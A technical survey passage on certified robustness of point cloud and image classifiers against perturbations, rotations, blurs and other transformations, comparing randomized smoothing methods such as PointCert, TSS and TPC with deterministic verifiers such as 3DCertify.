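PointGuard's certificate has a small probability of being wrong because it relies on a random sample of subsets. PointCert avoids this by dividing the cloud into a fixed number of separate parts and classifying all of them.

A hash function assigns each point to a part by turning the point's coordinates into a number that looks random. Inserting or deleting a point affects only one part, because the other points keep their assignments. Modifying a point affects at most two parts, the one it leaves and the one it enters. Fixing PointGuard's random seed would not work as well, because a single inserted point could then change every subset.

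The certificate comes from counting votes. Suppose the cloud has 400 parts, of which 300 are labeled "desk" and 59 "table", a lead of 241 votes. Each modified point can change two votes from "desk" to "table", which reduces the lead by four, so the prediction is safe against 60 modified points. An inserted or deleted point can reduce the lead by only two, so the prediction is safe against 120 insertions or deletions. These guarantees hold even if the attacker knows the hash function and chooses which parts the points enter, because the count assumes the worst choice.

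Zhang and colleagues tested PointCert on ModelNet40 clouds with 10,000 points and on scans of real objects. By dividing each ModelNet40 cloud into 400 parts of about 25 points, they certified 79% of the objects against 50 arbitrarily perturbed points. PointGuard and Gaussian smoothing certified 0% in the same comparison.

Neither of those zeros is informative. The Gaussian baseline used σ = 0.25 and again allowed each point to move by 3.46, so it could not certify even one modified point. For PointGuard, Zhang and colleagues chose subsets of 256 points to match PointCert's accuracy without an attack. At that size, certifying 50 modified points requires a lead of about 1.46, but no lead can exceed 1. PointGuard could not have certified more than about 26 modified points, whatever the votes.

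With subsets of 25 points, the same size as PointCert's parts, PointGuard would need a lead of only about 0.24 to cover 50 modified points. PointCert needs 0.5, since 50 modified points can affect 100 of its 400 parts. Zhang and colleagues report that PointGuard is much less accurate without an attack when its subsets are very small, which they attribute to estimating vote shares by sampling. But with 10,000 samples the estimates are off by only a few percentage points, which should matter only when the vote is close. As input to a classifier, a random subset of 25 points should also be much like a hashed part of 25 points. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that PointCert tolerates more modified points. Its clearer advantages are that its certificate has no failure probability and its vote takes 400 classifications instead of 10,000.

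The 79% comes from a base model trained on such parts. Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping an ordinary classifier and putting a completion network in front of it to fill in the rest of the shape from the 25 points, like the denoiser in front of an image classifier. This raised certified accuracy over the ordinary classifier alone, but training the classifier on parts worked better.

PointCert is weak when an attacker deletes thousands of points, because its parts become nearly empty. PointGuard's subsets always contain k points, and it was more accurate than PointCert under Zhang and colleagues' deletion attack. PointCert's guarantee also doesn't cover small shifts of the whole cloud, since changing the last digit of a coordinate can put a point in a different part.

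### A disputed certificate in the frequency domain

Zhou, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, tried to extend voting over subsets to small shifts of all the points. Their method, FreqCert, links each point to its nearest neighbours and computes wave-like patterns on the resulting network, some varying slowly across the shape and others quickly. It assigns each point to the pattern that is strongest there. It then draws 32 overlapping subsets of 128 points each, centred on different frequency ranges, and takes a majority vote over the subsets.

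For ModelNet40 objects with 1,024 points, they report nonzero certified accuracy up to a radius of about 0.12, whereas their Gaussian baseline certified nothing beyond 0.02. Both the certificate and the baseline have serious problems.

The proof does not show that the vote stays the same after a small shift. It relies on the shift not changing which points belong to which subset, but the points themselves still move. In PointGuard and PointCert, most subsets are exactly the same before and after the attack, so the base model must give them the same labels. When the whole cloud shifts, every subset is different, and the proof does not rule out the base model changing its answer on all of them. The argument about membership is also wrong, because it requires 2x + x² to be smaller than x/2 for a small positive x, which is never true. In addition, the subsets are drawn at random, and the radius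 formula does not account for this. The reported certified accuracies are therefore not established guarantees.

The Gaussian baseline used σ = 0.5, at which certifying a radius of 0.02 requires only about 52% of the votes. If the baseline certified nothing beyond that radius, its base model hardly ever gave the correct label in a clear majority of the noisy runs. Liu and colleagues had chosen the same noise level on the same dataset because it made the baseline's accuracy without an attack similar to PointGuard's. The most likely explanation for the poor result is that Zhou and colleagues did not train their baseline on noisy clouds, as they mention no such training.

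They also argue that Gaussian smoothing cannot give reliable certificates for point clouds, because small shifts change which points are neighbours and how preprocessing treats them. But the theorem allows any function as the base model, which can include the neighbour search and preprocessing as long as the noise is added first. Fischer and colleagues had certified results on ShapeNet this way four years earlier.

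FreqCert may still be useful as an empirical defence. It kept more than 70% accuracy under a standard attack with a norm of 1.0, over eight times its largest claimed certified radius.

### Using what the model ignores

Some point cloud models are built to return the same answer for every position or orientation of an object. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) uses this invariance to enlarge the set of attacks that Gaussian smoothing covers.

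Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so rotating a cloud before adding noise gives the same distribution as rotating it afterwards. The smoothed model therefore has the same invariance to rotations and shifts as the base model. A certificate of radius R around the clean cloud then also covers every rotated or shifted version of the clouds within that radius.

For a model that ignores position, the certificate holds whenever

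‖δ − δ̄‖ < R,

where δ̄ is the average movement of all the points. An attacker who pushes 1,024 points by 0.1 in the same direction makes a perturbation with a norm of 3.2, which is beyond any radius in the ShapeNet table. After subtracting the average movement, nothing is left, and the prediction is safe. For a model that ignores orientation, the corresponding step is to rotate the attacked cloud back until it fits the clean one as closely as possible, and then compare the remaining distance with R.

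Schuchardt and Günnemann tested this on ModelNet40 and on handwritten digits converted into flat point clouds, using invariant versions of PointNet and DGCNN. In one experiment, with σ = 0.1, they added a random perturbation with a norm of 0.1 to each cloud, rotated the result by up to 10 degrees and checked whether the certificate still covered it. The share of clouds covered by ordinary smoothing fell almost to zero at 2 degrees, while the share covered by the invariance-aware certificate hardly changed.

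The coordinates of a ModelNet40 cloud have an average norm of 19.17, so a rotation of 2 degrees about a random axis typically changes them by about 0.55. The drop occurs because this change exceeds the largest possible certified radius, which is about 0.32 with σ = 0.1 and 10,000 votes.

Rotating the cloud back uses only part of what invariance implies. The worst-case model in the proof of Cohen and colleagues has a flat decision boundary and is not invariant, so a certificate for invariant models can rule it out. Schuchardt and Günnemann derived the best possible certificate by searching for the worst model among only the invariant ones. It is identical to the simple version for shifts but strictly stronger for rotations, by a wide margin when the noise is large compared with the object. For example, with σ = 0.5, a cloud norm of 0.01 and a vote share of 80%, it covers a uniform enlargement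 of the cloud with a norm of up to 0.73, compared with about 0.4 for ordinary smoothing. But noise that heavy would make a real object unrecognizable. In the rotation experiment, the stronger certificate covered no additional clouds.

The invariance must be exact, because the proof requires the model to give the same answer for every rotation, not just similar accuracy. Training on rotated examples does not guarantee this. Exact invariance also discards information that some tasks need. For example, a model that ignores all rotations in the plane cannot tell a 6 from a 9.

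## What smoothing over a transformation's parameter requires

Rotating a 224 × 224 image by two degrees moves the pixels at its edge by almost four positions. If each of the 150,528 colour values changes by 0.05 as a result, the perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of about 19, which is about five times the largest radius that pixel noise with σ = 1.0 can certify from 100,000 votes.

Ordinary classifiers are vulnerable to rotation. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, tried 100 random rotations of up to 30 degrees on each image and kept the most harmful one. Accuracy fell from 76% to 56% on ImageNet and from 91% to 26% on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes.

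An attacker who rotates an image chooses a single number, the angle, so Fischer and his co-authors add the noise to the angle instead of the pixels. The base model classifies copies of the image rotated by random angles, and the smoothed model returns the most common class. Transformation-specific smoothing, as this approach is called, gives a certificate in degrees, but only if the transformation meets a condition that real image rotation violates.

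### When the theorem carries over

Write T_γ(x) for the image x transformed with parameter γ. An attacker submits T_γ(x), and the smoothed model transforms it again with random parameters β from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The base model therefore receives T_β(T_γ(x)). The theorem of Cohen and colleagues carries over if applying the transformation twice has the same effect as applying it once with the sum of the parameters:

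T_β(T_γ(x)) = T_{β+γ}(x).

A transformation with this property is called additive. The total parameter follows a Gaussian centred on 0 for the clean image and the same Gaussian shifted to γ for the attacked image. The original proof also uses two overlapping Gaussians, but here they lie on a line of parameter values. The rest of the proof is unchanged, and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is in the units of the parameter.

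If image rotation were additive, then with σ = 20° and a class that gets 95% of the votes, the radius would be 20° × 1.645, or about 33°. The calculation doesn't use the ℓ2 distance between the original and rotated images.

Brightness meets the condition, because adding b to every pixel and then b′ is the same as adding b + b′. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) used brightness noise with σ = 0.4, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. A shift of 0.4 is therefore one standard deviation, and certifying it takes 84% of the votes. The smoothed model was certified on 70.0% of ImageNet test images against every shift of up to 0.4, although the largest of these has an ℓ2 norm of about 155. Its accuracy without an attack was 72.2%, compared with 74.4% for an undefended network. The drop in accuracy is small because the base model only has to tolerate lighter and darker pictures, and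 their contents stay clearly visible.

This result assumes that pixel values can go outside the range from 0 to 1. If software cuts off values above 1, brightening a picture and then darkening it does not restore the original, so two changes in a row are no longer equivalent to one change with the sum of their parameters.

Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice equals applying it once with some combined parameter. This parameter need not be a sum, but it must depend smoothly and reversibly on the parameter of the second step. For example, changing brightness by b and contrast by k turns x into e^k(x + b). If the attacker uses (k, b) and the noise adds (k′, b′), the combined contrast is k + k′, but the combined brightness is b + e^(−k)b′. The attack therefore changes the spread of the brightness noise as well as its centre, and lowering the contrast by 20%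 makes the spread 25% wider. Li and colleagues first bound how far the wider noise can reduce the leading class's share, here from 95% to 88%, and then apply the usual argument to the shift.

Borders can break the condition too. If a row of pixels with the values 1, 2 and 3 moves one place to the right, the 3 leaves the picture, and moving the row back cannot restore it. Filling the gap with reflected pixels does not restore the 3 either, so shifts defined this way are not additive. Li and colleagues treat them as additive, which makes their certificates for translation doubtful. Shifts would be additive if pixels that left on one side came back in on the other. Since only a limited number of whole-pixel shifts exist, one can also check each directly.

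### Blur and one-sided noise

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. Its parameter α is the squared width of the weighting curve, and two blurs in a row are equivalent to one blur whose parameter is the sum of theirs. But α cannot be negative, because a negative blur would have to restore lost detail. Gaussian noise centred on 0 would produce a negative α half of the time.

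Li and colleagues therefore draw the blur from an exponential distribution, which produces only positive values. Let its mean be m. On the clean image the total blur can take any value above 0, while on the attacked image it is always at least α. In the range that both cover, each value is e^(α/m) times as likely after the attack. The worst base model gives the leading class A to all the lightly blurred copies that the attack eliminates, and the wrong answers to copies in the shared range. The share of wrong answers, 1 − p_A, then grows by the factor e^(α/m). It stays below one half as long as α is below

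R = m ln(1 / (2(1 − p_A))).

For m = 10 and p_A = 0.95, this gives 23, compared with 16 for Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation where negative values are allowed. Li and colleagues compared the exponential distribution with two other kinds of positive noise at equal variance, and the exponential gave the largest average radius on all three of their datasets.

They certified 51.6% of ImageNet images against every blur up to α = 36, where the blur's weighting curve has a standard deviation of six pixels. This requires 98.6% of the votes with m = 10. It would require 99.96% with m = 5, and they certified no images at that setting.

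Unlike a certificate for pixel perturbations, this certificate must be computed from the sharp original rather than the attacked image. Blurring an already blurred image further can't restore the sharp one, so the formula can't be used to determine from the blurred image how the smoothed model would have classified the sharp one.

### Why two rotations differ from one

After a rotation, most new pixel positions fall between old ones. Software fills them by interpolation, usually bilinear, which takes a weighted average of the four nearest old pixels and slightly blurs the picture. Rotating a photograph twice by 15 degrees interpolates it twice, so the result differs from a single 30-degree rotation. Scaling has the same problem. Rotation also pushes the corners out of the frame. Fischer et al. and Li et al. handle this by blacking out everything outside a central circle, but the interpolation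 error remains.

Fischer and colleagues tested what happens if one applies the theorem and ignores the error. They computed a radius for each of 30 CIFAR-10 images and then tried random rotations within it. For 14 images, at least one rotation changed the smoothed model's answer. With the corners blacked out, this happened for 10 images. It happened for none when they replaced the two successive rotations with a single rotation by the combined angle, so interpolation was responsible for all 10. On ImageNet, the answer changed for only one of 30 images.

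Smoothing over the angle without correcting for interpolation produces a radius that is not certified, but it still works well as an empirical defence. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy under the 100-angle attack from 56% to 76% without retraining the classifier.

### Bounding the interpolation error

Fischer and colleagues repair the proof by adding pixel noise inside the angle noise. They define the interpolation error as the difference between rotating twice and rotating once,

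ε(β, γ, x) = T_β(T_γ(x)) − T_{β+γ}(x),

and look for a number E that its ℓ2 norm does not exceed. They then smooth the base model with pixel noise in the usual way, so that its answer provably stays the same under any perturbation with a norm up to E. This inner model gives the same answer to the twice-rotated and the once-rotated picture. From its point of view rotation is additive, and an outer layer of smoothing with random angles gives a radius in degrees.

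The bound E may fail for a small share ρ of the random angles. To cover the worst case, the proof replaces p_A with p_A − ρ and p_B with p_B + ρ in the formula for the radius.

The error E must be small because the inner model has to withstand it. On ImageNet, the pixel noise had σ = 0.5, so withstanding an error of 1.20 requires 99.2% of the votes at a given angle. To reduce the error, Fischer and colleagues blur each image slightly before classifying it, which removes much of the fine detail that interpolation distorts.

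The guarantee depends on how the method computes E. The strongest version certifies an image that arrives already rotated, when neither the original nor the angle is known. For each pixel, it computes a range of values that covers every original that could have produced the received image, then uses the largest interpolation error over those ranges as E. On MNIST, a benchmark of small handwritten digits, the method was tested after an attack with rotations of up to 10 degrees. For 81% of the images, it predicted the correct label and proved that the original has the same label. On ImageNet, the pixel ranges were so wide that E was around 40, while the method can handle at most about 2.

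A weaker version estimates one value of E from many training images and measures how often it holds for others. These are the ImageNet results from 2020 for rotation:

| E | Share of images for which E holds | Certified at 0° | Certified at 10° | Certified at 20° | Certified at 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 75% | 30% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| 1.20 | 97% | 23% | 19% | 13% | 9% |
| 1.35 | 99% | 16% | 12% | 8% | 6% |

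The certificate may have no basis for a quarter of the images when E = 0.95. Raising E to 1.35 makes it more reliable, but the inner model can then rarely meet the requirement. These figures are corrected for a programming error in the original conference version.

A third version estimates E separately for each test image from its clean original. It reached a certified accuracy of 16% at 30 degrees, with 200 random angles per image. This version predicts how often new images will be safe, but it does not certify any particular one.

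On ImageNet, finding the largest error over all the attacker's angles took too much computation, so for both versions Fischer and colleagues used the largest error among a few random angles (ten in the version with a single E). They state that the ImageNet certificates therefore hold only against attacks that pick angles at random. The certificates don't cover an attacker who searches for the angle with the largest interpolation error.

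The low figures also reflect a weak base model, which had to handle rotation, heavy pixel noise and blurring at once and reached only 38% accuracy. On a simplified 10-class ImageNet, the base model's accuracy was 78%, and certified accuracy at 30 degrees was 61% with E = 1.20. Since the images were the same size, Fischer and colleagues concluded that the base model limits their method more than image size does.

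### Covering the angles with a grid

For rotation and scaling, Li and colleagues do without random parameters. Their smoothed model uses only pixel noise, and they certify a whole range of angles by checking many closely spaced ones:

1. They rotate the clean image by each angle on an evenly spaced grid, for example from −30 to 30 degrees.
2. They run ordinary randomized smoothing on every rotated picture. All of them must get the correct label, and the smallest of their ℓ2 radii is R.
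3. They compute an upper bound M on the ℓ2 distance between the picture at any angle in the range and the nearest picture on the grid.
4. If M is smaller than R, every possible rotation lies within the certified radius of some grid picture, so the smoothed model gives all of them the same label.

With σ = 0.5 and at least 95% of the votes at every angle, R is 0.82, so the grid has to be fine enough to keep M below 0.82. The method requires only that pixel values change continuously with the angle, apart from a finite number of jumps, so rotations don't have to compose.

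M is hard to compute because there are infinitely many angles between two grid points. Li and colleagues place a second, finer grid between each pair of neighbouring angles and measure the squared distance to the grid picture at each fine point. Between two fine points, the squared distance cannot exceed the average of its values at those points by more than L times their spacing, where L is a limit on how fast the squared distance can change with angle. They derive L from the image itself. Pixels farther from the centre move faster as the image rotates, and a pixel's value can change only as much as the original pixels along its path differ. The fine grid requires rotating the image many times but no extra runs of the network. For CIFAR-10, they use 556 angles on the main grid and 200 fine points in each gap.

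The table compares their ImageNet results, presented in 2021, for two transformations handled with the grid and two handled with noise on the parameter. All figures come from 500 test images, and the last column gives the undefended network's accuracy under the strongest attack they tried:

| Transformation | Range | Certified accuracy | Smoothed, no attack | Undefended, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
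| Brightness | ±0.4 | 70.0% | 72.2% | 18.4% |
| Gaussian blur | α up to 36 | 51.6% | 59.2% | 8.2% |
| Rotation | ±30° | 30.4% | 46.2% | 37.0% |
| Scaling | ±30% | 26.4% | 50.8% | 49.8% |

The 30.4% for rotation holds for every angle in the range, except with the usual small probability of failure. This guarantee is much stronger than the 16% of Fischer and colleagues, but it still requires the clean image, because rotating a received image back does not restore the original.

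The pixel noise used for the guarantee lowers accuracy without an attack from 74.4% to 46.2%. Under the strongest rotation attack, the smoothed model scored 37.8%, hardly more than the undefended network's 37.0%. For scaling, the undefended network did better. Li and colleagues explain that a single rotation or scaling is too weak an attack to do much damage on ImageNet, which leaves the proof as the main benefit. More pixel noise raised certified accuracy for rotation, from 9.8% at σ = 0.25 to 20.0% at σ = 1.0.

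### Deformations before interpolation

*DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) avoids the second interpolation by applying the noise to the pixel coordinates. A deformation specifies where in the old image to read the value of each new pixel. If the attacker's displacement and the random displacement are added before the software reads any values, it interpolates only once. Displacements add exactly, so the theorem carries over even though the finished images do not compose.

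In the general version, every pixel gets its own displacement. The certificate then covers any deformation whose displacements together have a norm below the radius, including one that twists only a small patch. But an ImageNet picture has about 100,000 displacement values, so the certified deformations are mostly too small to see. The other version adds noise to a few parameters that control the whole deformation. Rotation has one parameter, and an affine deformation, which can combine rotation, scaling, shearing and shifting, has six.

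With this version, Alfarra and colleagues certified 39% of ImageNet images and 91.8% of CIFAR-10 images against rotations of up to 10 degrees. Li and colleagues report 70.6% on CIFAR-10 over the same range, but their guarantee is different. The certificate in *DeformRS* compares predictions on pictures that the software has interpolated once from the clean image. If an attacker submits an already rotated picture, the smoothed model has to interpolate again, and the theorem does not cover that. Fischer and colleagues measured the effect of this second interpolation when they merged the two rotations into one and their violations disappeared. Alfarra and colleagues note that their attack model differs from those of the two earlier papers and that the results are not directly comparable.

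### Transformations without a formula

Some image changes have no simple formula to analyse. Zoom blur, the streaking that appears when a lens zooms during an exposure, is one example, and pixelation is another. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a neural network to imitate such a transformation and certify the imitation. The network has the form

τ(θ, x) = H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)).

F₁ encodes the transformation's parameter θ, F₂ encodes the image, and H turns the sum of the two codes into the transformed picture. Adding the codes restores some of the structure that the theorem needs. Hao and colleagues must add extra noise to the sum to mask the remaining mismatch.

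The radius has the same form as for an additive transformation, but divided by M* = √(1 + D²). D measures the mismatch between how fast the code of the attacked picture changes with the attacker's parameter and how fast the code of the parameter changes with the noise. If the two rates always agree, D is 0 and the radius doesn't shrink. If D is 2, the radius is less than half as large.

The proof covers the network's imitation of the transformation, but an attacker uses the transformation itself. Hao and colleagues bound the effect of this difference and argue that the effect is negligible in practice. The certificate is therefore only as reliable as the bound on the network's imitation error. The methods for blur and brightness do not have this weakness.

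Unlike these transformations, camera motion can reveal things that the original photograph does not show, so transforming the photograph alone cannot produce the new view. Hu and colleagues proposed camera-motion smoothing, which adds noise to the camera's position or angle, and later pixel-wise smoothing, which adds it to the pixels instead. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) names both as certified defences for visual perception. To obtain pictures from other viewpoints, Hu's group built MetaRoom, a dataset of indoor scenes with dense three-dimensional point clouds, from which software can compute the view at any camera position.

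Methods that analyse the network directly, without random noise, can handle only tiny camera movements on this dataset. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a MetaRoom task with movements such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, using networks of four and six layers and images of 32 × 56 pixels. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) still describes camera motion as an open problem. It bounds every pixel value without sampling by using homographies, formulas that describe how the image of a flat surface changes as the camera moves. It applies the method to a classifier for airport runways.

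*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) replaces pixel noise with computer-generated views of the object in radar images. It reports better accuracy under attack than ordinary randomized smoothing with the same number of classifier runs, but these results are measured accuracies, not certified radii.

### Combined transformations

A certificate for rotation covers only pictures that differ from the original by a rotation. If an attacker rotates a photograph by five degrees and also darkens it slightly, a 30-degree certificate gives no protection unless its proof also covers changes in brightness. Combining a rotation certificate with a brightness certificate does not solve this, because each assumes the other change is absent.

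Combined transformations can also lose properties that each has alone. Fischer and colleagues give rotation and translation as an example. Even without interpolation, shifting a picture and then rotating it about its centre gives a different result from rotating it first, so the parameters of the combined transformation do not add up.

Li and colleagues extended the grid method to a few combinations. On ImageNet, certified accuracy fell from 30.4% for rotations of up to 30 degrees to 26.8% when the attacker could also change the brightness by up to 0.2. Also allowing a pixel perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.05 lowered it only to 26.6%. The smoothed model already uses pixel noise, so the certificate covers a small extra perturbation wherever R exceeds M by enough. A model smoothed only over random angles would not have this margin.

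When nobody has modelled a change, a model's accuracy under it can be measured but not certified. Li and colleagues tested a model smoothed over blur, brightness, contrast and translation on ImageNet pictures with severe artificial corruptions such as fog, snow and frost. It labelled 21.9% correctly, compared with 18.3% for an undefended network and 25.7% for AugMix, a training method that mixes several distorted versions of each picture and offers no certificate.

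## Point clouds and lidar detectors under rotation, twisting and tapering

Rotating a point cloud requires no interpolation. A rotation matrix maps each point to a new position that can lie anywhere in space, whereas a rotated image has to fit back onto a grid of pixels. Turning a cloud by 15 degrees twice about the same axis gives the same result as turning it once by 30 degrees, apart from rounding errors. Noise on the angle therefore gives a certificate in degrees without the corrections that images need.

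This simple case covers only rotations about one fixed axis, but an attacker can tilt the object in any direction. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) cites an attack that succeeded in 95% of cases with three-dimensional rotations as small as 2.81 degrees.

### Which transformations add up

Take the z-axis as the vertical. A shear moves the point (x, y, z) to (x + az, y + bz, z), so the object leans over like a pushed stack of cards. The height z stays the same, so a second shear with parameters a′ and b′ gives

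(x + (a + a′)z, y + (b + b′)z, z),

which is a single shear with the summed parameters. A twist turns each point about the vertical by an angle θz, in proportion to its height. Heights again stay the same, so two twists turn the point by (θ + θ′)z in total. Shears, twists and rotations about one fixed axis are all additive, and so is a twist combined with a rotation about the same axis.

Tapering makes an object narrower towards one end by moving each point to (x(1 + θz), y(1 + θz), z). Two tapers in a row multiply the horizontal coordinates by

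(1 + θz)(1 + θ′z) = 1 + (θ + θ′)z + θθ′z².

No single taper produces the z² term. For example, applying a taper with θ = 0.2 twice scales the object's width by 1.21 at height 0.5 and by 0.81 at height −0.5. A single taper that scales the width by 1.21 at height 0.5 scales it by 0.79 at height −0.5.

Two rotations about different axes combine into a single rotation, but its angle and axis are not the sums of the original angles and axes. Rotating 90 degrees about the x-axis and then 90 degrees about the y-axis is the same as rotating 120 degrees about a diagonal axis. Reversing the order gives a different diagonal axis.

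### A certificate for each class

*TPC* (Chu, Li and Li, 2022) sorts transformations by these properties and gives each class its own certificate. For additive transformations, it adds Gaussian noise to the parameter and uses the usual radius. With 1,000 noisy copies per object and a failure probability of 0.001, that radius is at most 2.46σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Certifying every rotation about the vertical axis, up to 180 degrees either way, therefore requires a σ of at least 73 degrees, so the base model has to recognize the object from nearly any side.

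When an attacker combines a twist t with a rotation r, each can have its own noise level, σ_t and σ_r. As with separate noise levels for different parts of an image, the prediction is safe as long as (t/σ_t)² + (r/σ_r)² < (Φ⁻¹(p_A))².

Linear changes of the coordinates are not additive, but two in a row always equal a single one, as with the image transformations that Li and colleagues called resolvable. They move a point p to (I + A)p, where I leaves the point in place and A is a matrix with nine free entries, and they include every rotation, shear and stretch. If the attacker uses A and the noise adds E, the combined change is A + E + EA. The term EA distorts the noise. The proof first bounds how far a distortion of a given size can reduce the leading class's share, from p_A to some lower value p̃. It then certifies every A whose squared entries have a sum with a square root of at most

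R = σΦ⁻¹(p̃) / (1 + σΦ⁻¹(p̃)).

This is always below 1, because a change of size 1 can flatten the whole cloud onto a plane, and random linear changes cannot restore the lost dimension.

Tapering fits neither scheme, and for general rotations the distribution of the combined rotation is too complicated to use. For both, Chu and colleagues add noise to the point coordinates and check a grid of parameters, as Li and colleagues did for image rotation. The change between neighboring grid values is easier to bound than it is for images because a formula gives the movement of each point. In a cloud that fits inside a ball of radius 1, tapering by θ moves each point by at most θ/2, so a cloud of N points changes by at most θ√N/2 in Euclidean norm.

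A grid of 21 evenly spaced values could cover tapers from −0.5 to 0.5 on clouds of 64 points. Every taper in that range is within 0.025 of a grid value, and each of the 21 tapered clouds needs a certified radius of at least 0.1. In a separate test on untapered 64-point clouds, 70.8% of objects had that radius. With 1,024 points, the same radius would require a grid four times as fine.

General rotations need a grid over three parameters, two for the direction of the axis and one for the angle, so halving the spacing takes about eight times as many grid points. Each grid point gets 10,000 noisy copies, and the allowed failure probability is split among all the grid points.

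### Results on ModelNet40

Chu and colleagues trained PointNet classifiers on ModelNet40 clouds of 64 points, using examples of the transformation they later certified. They compared the results with those of 3DCertify, the method of Lorenz and colleagues, which bounds the network's outputs without any noise. These are the certified accuracies from 2022:

| Transformation | Range | TPC | 3DCertify |
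|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation about the vertical | ±20° | 84.2% | 81.8% |
| Rotation about the vertical | ±60° | 83.8% | 81.0% |
| Rotation about the vertical | ±180° | 81.3% | – |
| Shear | up to 0.03 | 83.4% | 59.8% |
| Shear | up to 0.2 | 77.7% | – |
| Twist | ±20° | 83.8% | 20.3% |
| Twist | ±180° | 64.3% | – |
| Tapering | ±0.1 | 78.1% | 69.0% |
| Tapering | ±0.2 | 76.5% | 23.9% |
| Rotations about three axes in turn | ±5° each | 69.2% | 49.6% |
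| Rotation about any axis | up to 15° | 55.5% | – |
| Any linear change | up to 0.2 | 59.9% | – |
| Twist, tapering and rotation together | ±20°, ±0.2, ±1° | 63.1% | 4.6% |

Smoothing certifies almost as many objects against every rotation about the vertical axis as against rotations of up to 20 degrees. Rotations about an arbitrary axis are much harder to certify, and certified accuracy falls from 78.5% at 5 degrees to 55.5% at 15 degrees. The result for three axes follows from the certificate for a single arbitrary axis, because three rotations of up to 5 degrees each combine into one rotation of at most 10 degrees.

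The certificate for linear changes covers the widest range of attacks. A linear change of size 0.2 can be a rotation of about 8 degrees around any axis, a shear, a stretch, or a mixture of these. A model certified at this size withstands whichever of these the attacker chooses.

The choice of network also makes a large difference. CurveNet, a newer and more complex design than PointNet, did better on every transformation in the comparison:

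| Transformation | Range | PointNet | CurveNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation about the vertical | ±180° | 81.3% | 85.4% |
| Shear | up to 0.2 | 77.7% | 87.8% |
| Twist | ±180° | 64.3% | 86.2% |
| Tapering | ±0.2 | 76.5% | 88.6% |
| Any linear change | up to 0.2 | 59.9% | 77.7% |

CurveNet is also more accurate without an attack, which probably explains part of its lead, but for twists the lead is 22 points. Smoothing can use a better network immediately, while a method that analyses the network has to handle every new kind of layer.

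### Bounding the network directly

For a range of angles, 3DCertify bounds each coordinate of each point above and below by linear functions of the angle, then passes these bounds through the network layer by layer. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score, no transformation in the range can change the label.

A rotating point moves along an arc, so a straight line approximates its path well only over a small range of angles. At distance 1 from the axis, the line is off by up to about 0.06 for rotations of ±20 degrees, but only by 0.00015 for ±1 degree. 3DCertify can therefore split a range into pieces and certify each one separately. For ±60 degrees about the vertical, 60 pieces of 2 degrees each were enough to certify 95.7% of the correctly classified objects. Each additional parameter multiplies the number of pieces. Rotations of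 ±5 degrees about three axes take 125 pieces, and ±10 degrees would take 1,000.

Much of the precision is lost inside the network. Shearing is exactly linear in its parameters, so the bounds on the point positions have no error, yet the share of certified objects fell from 93.5% for shearing of 0.02 to 70.7% for 0.03. PointNet's main difficulty is the step that keeps the largest value of each feature across all points, because any point might supply the maximum and the bounds have to allow for all of them. Lorenz and colleagues developed tighter bounds for this step by combining up to ten values at a time. For rotations of ±3 degrees without splitting, this raised the certified share on 1,024-point clouds from 28.1% to 37.1%. The certified share on 64-point clouds was 93.5%.

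Like the Lipschitz bound for segmentation, the guarantee has no failure probability and applies to the network itself. But Lorenz and colleagues could certify only PointNet, and they had to remove its T-Nets (small subnetworks that realign the input) because current methods cannot bound them efficiently.

### How much of the gap is due to smoothing

The best-known result of the comparison, the rise from 20.3% to 83.8% for twists, overstates the advantage of smoothing. Chu and colleagues used 3DCertify's published results instead of running it on their own models. Those results count only correctly classified objects, so they converted them to shares of all objects. They had also trained their own base models on the transformation being tested, while the 3DCertify model had been trained only with random rotations about the vertical axis.

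The published figure for twists also appears to come from a run without splitting. In the same set of results, 3DCertify certified only 8.7% of objects against three-axis rotations of ±1.5 degrees, but with splitting it certified 72.8% at ±2 degrees. A twist has a single parameter, so splitting would take little computation. Without splitting, 3DCertify certified 76.1% of the correctly classified objects at ±10 degrees, and dividing the ±20 degree range into two or four pieces might have brought its result close to that figure.

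Smoothing leads by less than three points for rotations about the vertical axis, where the published results do use splitting. Chu and colleagues list ±180 degrees as a range 3DCertify cannot handle, but it would take only three times as many pieces as ±60 degrees. The lead of about 20 points for three-axis rotations is better evidence for smoothing, although the models still differ. The two tapering experiments also differ, because 3DCertify's version has a second parameter that makes its range slightly wider.

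The ranking reverses when every coordinate may shift independently by up to 0.01. On 256-point clouds, 3DCertify certified 67.0% of objects and smoothing 47.0%. Smoothing with Gaussian noise certifies an ℓ2 radius, and a shift of 0.01 in all 768 coordinates has an ℓ2 norm of 0.28. A radius that large also covers many attacks that move single coordinates by more than 0.01. Lorenz and colleagues had also trained their network to keep the bounds tight. With such training, deterministic methods can handle larger clouds too. A model for 2,048-point clouds reached an accuracy of 77.4%, and they certified 94.9% of the objects it classified correctly.

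### The same weights under both methods

Pérez, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *3DeformRS*, provide a better comparison because they smoothed the networks that Lorenz and colleagues had trained. The table gives the share of correctly classified objects certified against rotations of ±3 degrees about the vertical:

| Points per cloud | 3DCertify, without splitting | 3DeformRS |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 97.5% | 98.8% |
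| 64 | 93.5% | 97.8% |
| 256 | 66.7% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 37.1% | 100% |

The networks are evidently robust to such rotations at every size, and the decline under 3DCertify comes from its bounds. Splitting the rotation range would narrow the gap here too. When Pérez and colleagues ran 3DCertify on 64 points with 2-degree pieces, it certified 99%.

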